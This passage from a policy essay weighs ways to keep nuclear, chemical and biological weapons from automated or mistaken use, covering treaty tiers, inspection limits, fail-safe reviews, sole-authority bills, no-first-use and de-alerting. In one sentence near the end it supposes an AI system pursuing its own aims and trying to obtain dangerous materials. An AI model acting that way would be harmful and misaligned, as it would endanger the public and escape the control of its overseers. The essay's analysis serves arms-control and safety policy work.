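Kallenborn suggests in Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons* that governments might agree more easily on a treaty that singled out the most dangerous weapons. The model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which divides chemicals into three schedules with different restrictions. A treaty could sort autonomous weapons by how likely they are to make a mistake and how badly civilians would suffer if they did. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would go in the lowest tier, and a weapon that uses machine learning to hunt people in a higher one. Autonomous nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons would go in the top tier, and Kallenborn says they "should never be used".

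Negotiators would concentrate on weapons that put civilians at high risk and have little military value. The 1997 landmine treaty took a similar approach, banning anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. An automatic nuclear launch system is a good candidate for such rules because no government is currently known to want one.

That also limits what a ban could achieve. In the earlier example, the chance that some state would delegate added 0.02 percentage points to the annual risk of nuclear war. A treaty that halved that chance would remove 0.01 points. This reduction is small but still valuable, because a large nuclear war would be so destructive. The treaty might matter more if a country with a small, vulnerable arsenal began to want automatic retaliation, because its leaders would have to break or leave the treaty instead of just approving a secret project.

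A ban on use alone would take effect too late, because a government could build an automatic launch system, test it and leave it switched off without breaking the treaty until the system launched missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by also banning the development, production and stockpiling of chemical weapons. An equivalent rule for nuclear launch would ban any connection that let a computer send a valid launch order without a person. Kallenborn asks what penalties, such as economic sanctions or even military action, should follow if a state used a banned weapon. The threat of such penalties might deter a government from building the system, but it would be of little use after an automatic launch.

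### What an inspector could check

Inspectors are good at counting large objects that take a long time to build. Suppose that a missile silo takes a year to construct and that satellites have a 10% chance of spotting the work in any given week. The chance that they spot it before the silo is finished is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{52} \approx 99.6\%$$

A launch computer is a much harder target. Suppose that a government promises never to use automatic mode but secretly does so for 5% of the year, and that inspectors make ten surprise visits at random times. The chance that at least one visit finds the computer in automatic mode is

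$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Even that estimate is optimistic. The chance would fall to almost zero if officers could switch the computer back to manual before the inspectors got inside. A government would also be most likely to choose automatic mode in a crisis, when it would be less willing to let foreign inspectors in.

Inspectors could ask to see the program and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, then compare it with the fingerprint on the next visit. A match would show that the file was the same, but not that the launch computer was running it, that no second computer was connected, or that nobody had swapped the program between visits and then restored it. Even complete access to a neural network might not reveal how the system would behave in a crisis unlike any in its tests.

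Few governments would allow this much access anyway. Mennesson and Harjani note that nuclear states have consistently been reluctant to reveal details of their command systems. They have good reason, since an enemy who understood a system could more easily disable or deceive it. Even the older kind of inspection is now at risk, because New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026.

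An inspector might learn more from physical equipment. If the warning computers have no connection to the launch transmitter, and a person has to turn a key or enter a code from a sealed envelope to send an order, software cannot launch the missiles by that route. Engineers could design the equipment so that an inspector could see that the two are not connected without learning any codes. But the inspector would be checking only one route, and a government determined to cheat could build another elsewhere.

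A government that automated its weapons to deter an attack would announce the system, so inspectors would not have to discover it. Inspection would be harder if the government automated for another reason, perhaps because it didn't trust its own officers or wanted to be certain of revenge. It would then have no reason to announce the system and might fear that doing so would help an enemy defeat it.

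### Confidence-building and design measures

Governments can reduce some misunderstandings without inspections. In resolution 80/23, the Assembly calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures. Nuclear powers could tell one another which steps people carry out between a warning and a launch, describe past false alarms, or let foreign officers watch a crew demonstrate how it would reject an invalid order.

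During the Cold War, Korobushin believed that a recording of the president's voice could trigger a launch. A credible account of how American flying command posts worked might have changed his mind, and so weakened one Soviet motive for automation. But Soviet officials might have assumed the Americans were lying, so a demonstration would probably have been more convincing than a statement.

A government can also build its own rule into the equipment, even if no one else can verify it. If a launch requires a person to turn a physical key, later officials can't automate it with a quiet software update. They would have to rebuild part of the system, so more people would know and could object. This is weaker than a verified treaty, but it protects against gradual or careless delegation, which may be more likely than a deliberate decision to hand the launch to a machine.

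### Fail-safe reviews

In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged all countries with nuclear weapons to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are regular, independent examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to reduce the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress required another in 2021.

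Williams, writing for the group, argues that because of AI, reviewers can no longer be sure that a system will behave mostly as its designers intended, that people will make the important judgements, or that engineers can test new technology adequately. A review team would also need both AI and nuclear experts, because most builders of advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI.

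A fail-safe review avoids the main difficulty of a treaty because a government can give its own cleared experts access that it would never give a rival. Those experts could trace a satellite reading all the way to the president's briefing and find every point where software filters or interprets it.

They could also measure whether human approval is a real check. Reviewers could feed false alarms into exercises and record how often officers pass them as genuine attacks. If officers passed half of all false alarms, seven false alarms would reveal at least one mistake more than 99% of the time. Showing that officers are reliable would take longer, because they would have to catch 29 false alarms in a row before reviewers could be 95% confident that they pass fewer than one in ten.

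Such tests have drawbacks. Officers who suspect an exercise may be more sceptical than they would be in a real crisis, which would make the results look too good. If they don't know it is an exercise, the test could cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. The exercises would also have to run on separate equipment, to avoid repeating the false alarm of November 1979.

The larger weakness is that a review depends on the government wanting it to succeed. A government that had deliberately delegated a launch decision to a machine could appoint friendly reviewers or ignore their findings, and other countries would probably see only a summary. A review is therefore most useful for a government that intends to keep people in control but might be losing that control without realising it.

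### When approval becomes a formality

All the nuclear pledges allow a person to approve a launch without seriously checking the warning. A government whose officers approved a launch in response to half of all false alarms, as in the earlier example, could lose most of the protection that human control provides without breaking its pledge.

A pledge could even increase the risk if it made officials less careful about everything that happens before the decision. Suppose a government, reassured that every launch needs a person's approval, installs a more sensitive warning system that gives twice as many false alarms. If the officer still approves a launch for half of them, there will be a mistaken launch every ten years, as often as if the old system had launched by itself.

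Even a weak form of human approval has some advantages over a program that launches by itself. The person might refuse, which matters most when the machine's recommendation is absurd or the order comes from a reckless leader. Investigators, legislators and officers' own colleagues also have someone to question about how the check works.

Governments could strengthen the pledges by specifying how the human check must work as well as requiring one. They could promise, for example, that nobody will recommend a launch based on only one type of sensor, that officers will have access to data the AI has not filtered, and that independent reviewers will regularly measure how often those officers accept false alarms. They could do all this without publishing software or codes. The Geneva draft already contains similar measures for conventional weapons, including training, realistic tests and displays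 that operators can understand.

The most important promise would be to give people a minimum time to examine a warning, and it would be the hardest to keep. A government that plans to launch before an enemy's missiles land, perhaps with less than ten minutes' warning, cannot promise that time. It would first have to change its war plans or have forces that could survive the attack.

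## Measures aimed at the weapons and at those who can order their use

Anyone who thinks the main risk comes from payloads and human choices would start by changing war plans and forces rather than by seeking promises about AI. The options include banning the payloads, limiting who can order a nuclear strike, promising not to strike first, making missiles slower to launch and controlling access to dangerous materials. The bans on chemical and biological weapons already bind most countries, and they cover autonomous versions of those weapons without mentioning autonomy.

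### Chemical and biological bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, explains that members of the later convention, in force since 1975, also promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire them. The ban covers pathogens and toxins held without a peaceful justification and, separately, "weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents" for hostile purposes. An aircraft built to spray a pathogen is therefore illegal even while its tanks are empty, whether a pilot, a remote operator or a program flies it.

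The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Under the definitions published by the OPCW, toxic chemicals are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the types and quantities must fit the stated purpose. Chlorine that a waterworks may lawfully keep would therefore be a chemical weapon in a drone meant to gas soldiers. The definition depends on the intentions of the people who made or kept the chemical, so a government could not defend itself by saying that a machine chose the victims.

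The convention also covers munitions designed to release toxic chemicals, and equipment designed for use directly with those munitions. Lawyers could argue about whether a program that timed the release of nerve agent was "equipment", but the answer would rarely matter because the agent itself would already be illegal.

Law enforcement is one of the permitted purposes, so police may use tear gas domestically, and nothing in the definitions requires an officer to decide when to release it. If a police drone sprayed a crowd without an officer's decision, other laws might forbid that, but the purpose test would not do so merely because the release was autonomous. A rule about autonomy could fill this gap.

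The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires governments to stop non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Means of delivery include missiles, rockets and "other unmanned systems" capable of delivering the weapons and "specially designed for such use". This covers a drone built to spray a pathogen, whether it chooses its own target or a person steers it. It doesn't cover an ordinary farm drone, although governments would still have to outlaw the pathogen weapon the drone carried. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that the resolution binds every UN member, but that its effect depends largely on how well members carry it out.

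Autonomous chemical and biological weapons are already unlawful for members of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, respectively. The reported use of tear gas by drones in Ukraine suggests that members do not always comply. Egypt and North Korea have never joined the chemical convention, and the biological convention has no inspectorate like the chemical convention's OPCW.

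The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons but accepts that five already have them, and it does not specify who or what may decide to launch them. Resolution 1540 leaves rights under that treaty unchanged. A newer treaty bans nuclear weapons, including their use by a machine. It had 74 members by October 2025, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of UN resolutions and other documents. None of those members has nuclear weapons. The countries that could automate a nuclear launch have promised at most to keep people in control, and no treaty requires them to.

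### Requiring a second person's consent

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and that neither can overrule the order. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officer, would join a conference to confirm that the order was genuine and that the president was fully informed. Officers must obey a legal order from a competent authority, so they could refuse an illegal one, but they might have only minutes to decide whether it was legal.

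Several members of Congress want to limit this power, known as sole authority. Scott Peters, a Democrat from California, describes one proposal in *Nuclear war shouldn’t come down to just one person* (Peters, 2026). The defence secretary would have to certify that an order for a nuclear first strike was valid and legal. The bill, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would withhold money from any first strike that does not meet its conditions. The secretary would have to notify congressional leaders no more than seven days before the strike. The secretary might therefore have signed the certificate several days earlier, and the situation could have changed since then.

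A stricter bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require prior authorisation from Congress, according to the Council for a Livable World, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. Congress is much more independent of the president than a cabinet member is. But it is slow, and an open debate could warn the target.

Scott Peters accepts that both main criticisms of his bill have some merit. Some people say it would restrict the president too much in a crisis, and others say it is too weak because it makes an exception for launch on warning. The first criticism is less convincing for a strike that nobody has to carry out within minutes. The second is more serious, because the bill addresses a president who wants to start a nuclear war but does little about one misled by a false alarm. If the president believed enemy missiles were on their way, the exception would apply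 and no second person would have to agree to a launch.

The president also appoints the defence secretary and can dismiss one who refuses. If each secretary had an even chance of refusing an unjustified order, and the president was willing to try three, all three would refuse only one time in eight. But dismissals take time and attract attention. In 1973, Richard Nixon lost his attorney general and deputy attorney general before finding an official who would fire the Watergate special prosecutor, and the public outcry badly damaged his presidency. Even a few hours' delay would give a president's advisers a chance to argue against the order.

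The constitutional objection to limiting the president's power to launch nuclear weapons is that the president is commander in chief. In 2017, at the time of a Senate hearing, the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* that it was unresolved whether Congress could limit this power. By contrast, Markey's proposed amendment in the U.S. Senate (2025) states that a first nuclear strike without a declaration of war would violate the Constitution, because only Congress may declare war.

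The war with Iran has made the question more urgent for supporters of reform. *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argues that President Trump has many of the psychological characteristics that might lead to unwise nuclear use. On 30 October 2026, more than 200 groups asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Common Dreams, *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*, 2026). One of the organisers, Back from the Brink, alleged that Trump had repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons once the midterm elections were over. Judging a leader's psychology from a distance is unreliable, but the case for requiring a second person's consent doesn't depend on this president, because every successor will have the same power.

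*Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that the department is "increasing [nuclear] options available to the President". More options might let a president choose a smaller strike. But in the survey experiment described earlier, adding a much larger strike to the choices raised support for using a nuclear weapon at all.

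Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. In November 2026 the Senate again rejected a resolution to limit the president's power to strike Iran, even though many Republicans were frustrated with the war, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* (2026). A Congress unwilling to limit that power seems unlikely to restrict nuclear orders, especially as the president could veto either bill.

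### Promising not to strike first

A no-first-use pledge is a promise to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. If rivals believe it, they have less reason to fear a surprise attack, and so less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

Take the earlier leader who had only a 10% chance of being able to retaliate after waiting, and who would launch at once if retaliation mattered more than about 6 times as much as avoiding a mistaken war. Suppose that the enemy's pledge lowers the chance that the alarm is real from 15% to 5%. Retaliation would now have to matter more than

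$$\frac{0.95}{0.05 \times 0.9} \approx 21$$

times as much. The pledge makes a mistaken launch less likely without any change to the warning system, but only if the leader remembers it and believes it while the alarm is sounding.

Leaders have good reason to doubt such a pledge. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, yet the engineer Viktor Surikov later said the preferred Soviet plan was to strike first. Podvig's account of Soviet planning is more consistent with the promise, but American officials could not have determined at the time whether Soviet plans matched it. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

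The other main objection is that the threat of first use may also deter non-nuclear attacks. A country facing a larger conventional army might want to keep that threat, and allies who rely on it might build their own nuclear weapons if it disappeared. The strength of this objection depends on whether others believe the threat, which they may not, because carrying it out could bring nuclear retaliation. A government that gave up first use would have to protect allies who relied on it in some other way, such as with more troops.

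China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first. India has a similar policy but makes an exception for a chemical or biological attack. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Pakistan and North Korea have made no such promise. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly called on nuclear powers to negotiate a binding joint pledge. The call was part of a wider disarmament resolution that passed by 114 votes to 44, with 19 abstentions.

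A no-first-use pledge also conflicts with launch on warning, because a country that launched on a false alarm would be striking first, even though its leaders would think they were retaliating. If China moves towards launch on warning, it could break its pledge by mistake. A pledge would not stop a government from building a fully automatic version of Perimeter, because automatic retaliation after nuclear explosions is compatible with no first use.

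### Taking missiles off high alert

The United States and Russia keep many missiles ready to launch within minutes. Taking them off high alert means adding a physical step that makes a launch take hours or days, for example by storing the warheads apart from the missiles. A president could still order an attack in response to an alarm, but nobody could carry it out before it was clear whether the alarm was false.

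As an invented example, assume that false alarms take ten minutes to resolve on average and that the chance of resolving one in the next minute stays the same. The share still unresolved after $t$ minutes is

$$e^{-t/10}$$

or 45% after eight minutes, 5% after half an hour and 0.25% after an hour. Even the most stubborn alarm about long-range missiles would usually end within about half an hour, when the missiles either landed or failed to appear. An hour's delay could therefore prevent nearly all launches caused by false alarms. It would do so whether a person or a computer gave the order, provided that people had to restore the missiles by hand.

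Critics worry about what happens when a government puts its missiles back on alert. If one side needs an hour to do this and the other needs three, the faster side may feel pressure to use its two-hour advantage. Restoring the missiles could also look like preparation for an attack. These dangers are greatest if all of a country's weapons are off alert and the enemy knows where they are. A country with submarines hidden at sea could lower the readiness of its silo missiles and still be able to retaliate. This is largely why the measure suits the United States better than a country with a few missiles on land.

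Inspectors could check stored warheads more easily than software, provided that the country let them in.

The General Assembly voted on three texts about alert levels in late 2025. The votes are recorded in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*.

| What the resolution asks of nuclear powers | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep weapons at the lowest possible alert levels | 147 | 5 | 26 |
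| Remove all weapons from high alert, in a way others can verify | 130 | 39 | 12 |
| De-alert and deactivate weapons immediately | 114 | 44 | 19 |

Support fell as the demands became stronger. But each resolution covered many other subjects, so some countries may have voted against it for unrelated reasons. None of the resolutions is binding, and the United States and Russia still keep missiles on high alert.

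### Singer's alternative to symbolic measures

Singer wants governments to prioritize reducing existing dangers over "purely symbolic measures to keep AI from nuclear weapons". Singer mainly proposes regulating hypersonic delivery systems, such as boost-glide weapons, because they leave leaders less time to think. Singer also wants to reduce the incentives for arms races, perhaps by improving defences, and to teach political and military leaders what AI can and can't do.

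Inspectors can count hypersonic weapons too. Russia showed its Avangard glider to American inspectors in 2019 under New START. That treaty has expired, so the two countries would need a new agreement. China would have to join for it to cover the weapons that most worry the US government.

The gain in warning time might be small, however. A leader's warning time depends on the fastest weapon that could reach the capital. If an enemy cuts its gliders from 100 to ten, the leader still has to plan for one of the ten. Even a complete ban on gliders would leave missile submarines, which can fire from close to an enemy's coast. Lower numbers would still help, because ten weapons could not destroy a large nuclear force, and a country confident that its force would survive could wait before responding.

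Improving defences could also backfire. Better air defences around a city might reassure a government that feared a surprise attack, but defences against long-range missiles can make a rival fear that its retaliation would fail. Putin presented Poseidon and Burevestnik as answers to American missile defence. Hiding or hardening command posts is safer because it protects one country's ability to retaliate without threatening another's.

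Education costs little and is probably worthwhile, but it has to be thorough, given how people with a little knowledge of AI behaved in the aircraft-identification experiment.

Singer's dismissal of measures on AI goes too far. The same article lists American law and the Biden–Xi agreement among the reasons why machines are unlikely to control a launch. Singer thinks leaders would keep the decision even without such rules, but rules that help to stop a future government from giving it to machines have practical value.

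### Controlling access to materials and pathogens

Resolution 1540 requires every government to keep track of sensitive materials, protect them physically and control exports and borders. These measures reduce the chance that a thief or terrorist group obtains a payload. In the earlier example, that reduction outweighed the help that autonomous drones gave a small group.

The duty to secure materials applies regardless of who or what might try to take them. The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity", and lawyers might argue about whether an AI system pursuing its own aims is either. A laboratory that properly controlled access would be better protected against both people and AI systems, at least if it didn't give the AI system access.

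Chemicals are especially hard to control because industry uses so many of them. *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* (OPCW) warns that governments, terrorist groups or lone individuals could bring chemical weapons back and could produce them in an existing factory or even at home. Very strict rules would burden companies and researchers with good reasons to handle these materials. Some governments also lack the money or trained staff to enforce the rules they have, and the resolution invites others to help them.

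The resolution's duties cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but do not mention radiological ones. On radioactive sources, its preamble only refers to a recommended code of conduct. Controlling materials also does little about governments that already have large arsenals, and only those governments could automate a nuclear launch.

### What both programmes would support

Some measures reduce the risk on either view. The most valuable is probably more time to decide, which lets an officer question the machine and a frightened leader reconsider. Forces that can survive an attack provide that time and weaken the motive to automate.

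The Arms Control Association's Daryl Kimball combines the two programmes. He calls a human in the loop "necessary" but "insufficient", and also wants nuclear powers to stop planning for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. He also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A machine that can only block a launch can't cause a mistaken one, but it could prevent a justified retaliation, and hackers might trigger it to do that.

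The table shows how four of the nuclear measures would affect three ways in which a war might begin.

| Measure | Leader chooses to strike first | Person approves a launch on a false alarm | Machine launches on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of the launch decision | No effect | Little effect unless the check is real | Prevents it, if the government complies |
| Second person's consent to a first strike | Might prevent it | No effect if the bill exempts launch on warning | No effect if the bill exempts launch on warning |
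| No first use | Forbids it, but cannot stop it | Makes it less likely if rivals believe the pledge | Little effect unless the program allows for the pledge |
| Missiles off high alert | Delays it | Prevents nearly all cases | Prevents nearly all cases, if people must restore the missiles |

### Where the programmes compete

Singer complains that governments and campaigners devote too much of their limited time and influence to the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons. American government departments, foundations and AI companies have given millions of dollars to scores of research projects on the subject.

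Whether that effort is misplaced depends on each policy's chance of success as well as the size of the risk it addresses. In the earlier example, a treaty that halved the chance of delegation would remove 0.01 percentage points from the annual risk of nuclear war. Limits on leaders that cut the 0.5% annual risk of deliberate war by a tenth would remove 0.05 points, five times as much. But if the treaty had a 50% chance of success and the limits only a 10% chance, the expected benefit of each would be 0.005 points. If the chance of delegation then rose from 2% to 20%, the treaty's expected benefit would be ten times that of the limits.

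Human-control measures seem easier to adopt than limits on the weapons or on those who can order their use. Congress has made human control of nuclear launches national policy but has not restricted the president's sole authority to order them. At the UN, only nine countries voted against resolution 80/23, while 39 opposed the text on removing weapons from high alert and 44 opposed the one that included no first use. Singer would say that governments accept human control because they give up nothing by doing so, and that is partly true. Not all of the effort spent on one kind of measure could be redirected to the other, since an engineer who can design a firebreak may have no influence over a Senate vote.

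Predelegation, which gives officers advance authority to retaliate, creates a sharper conflict. Someone worried mainly about machines might rather give ten officers this authority than build an automatic system, but someone worried mainly about human choices would object that this adds ten people who could start a nuclear war. A government with vulnerable leaders can avoid choosing between the two only by making its command system harder to destroy.

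If governments adopted only the rules on human control, a president could still start a nuclear war alone, for any reason, without breaking any pledge. Missiles would remain ready to launch within minutes, and the rules would not keep a pathogen or a chemical weapon away from a group willing to release it by hand.

Governments that adopted only the measures on weapons and leaders could still let a machine retaliate after nuclear explosions. They could also give AI a larger role in the warning system without breaking a rule. A president and a defence secretary might then both have to approve a strike, but the second approval would add very little protection if both relied on the same mistaken assessment.
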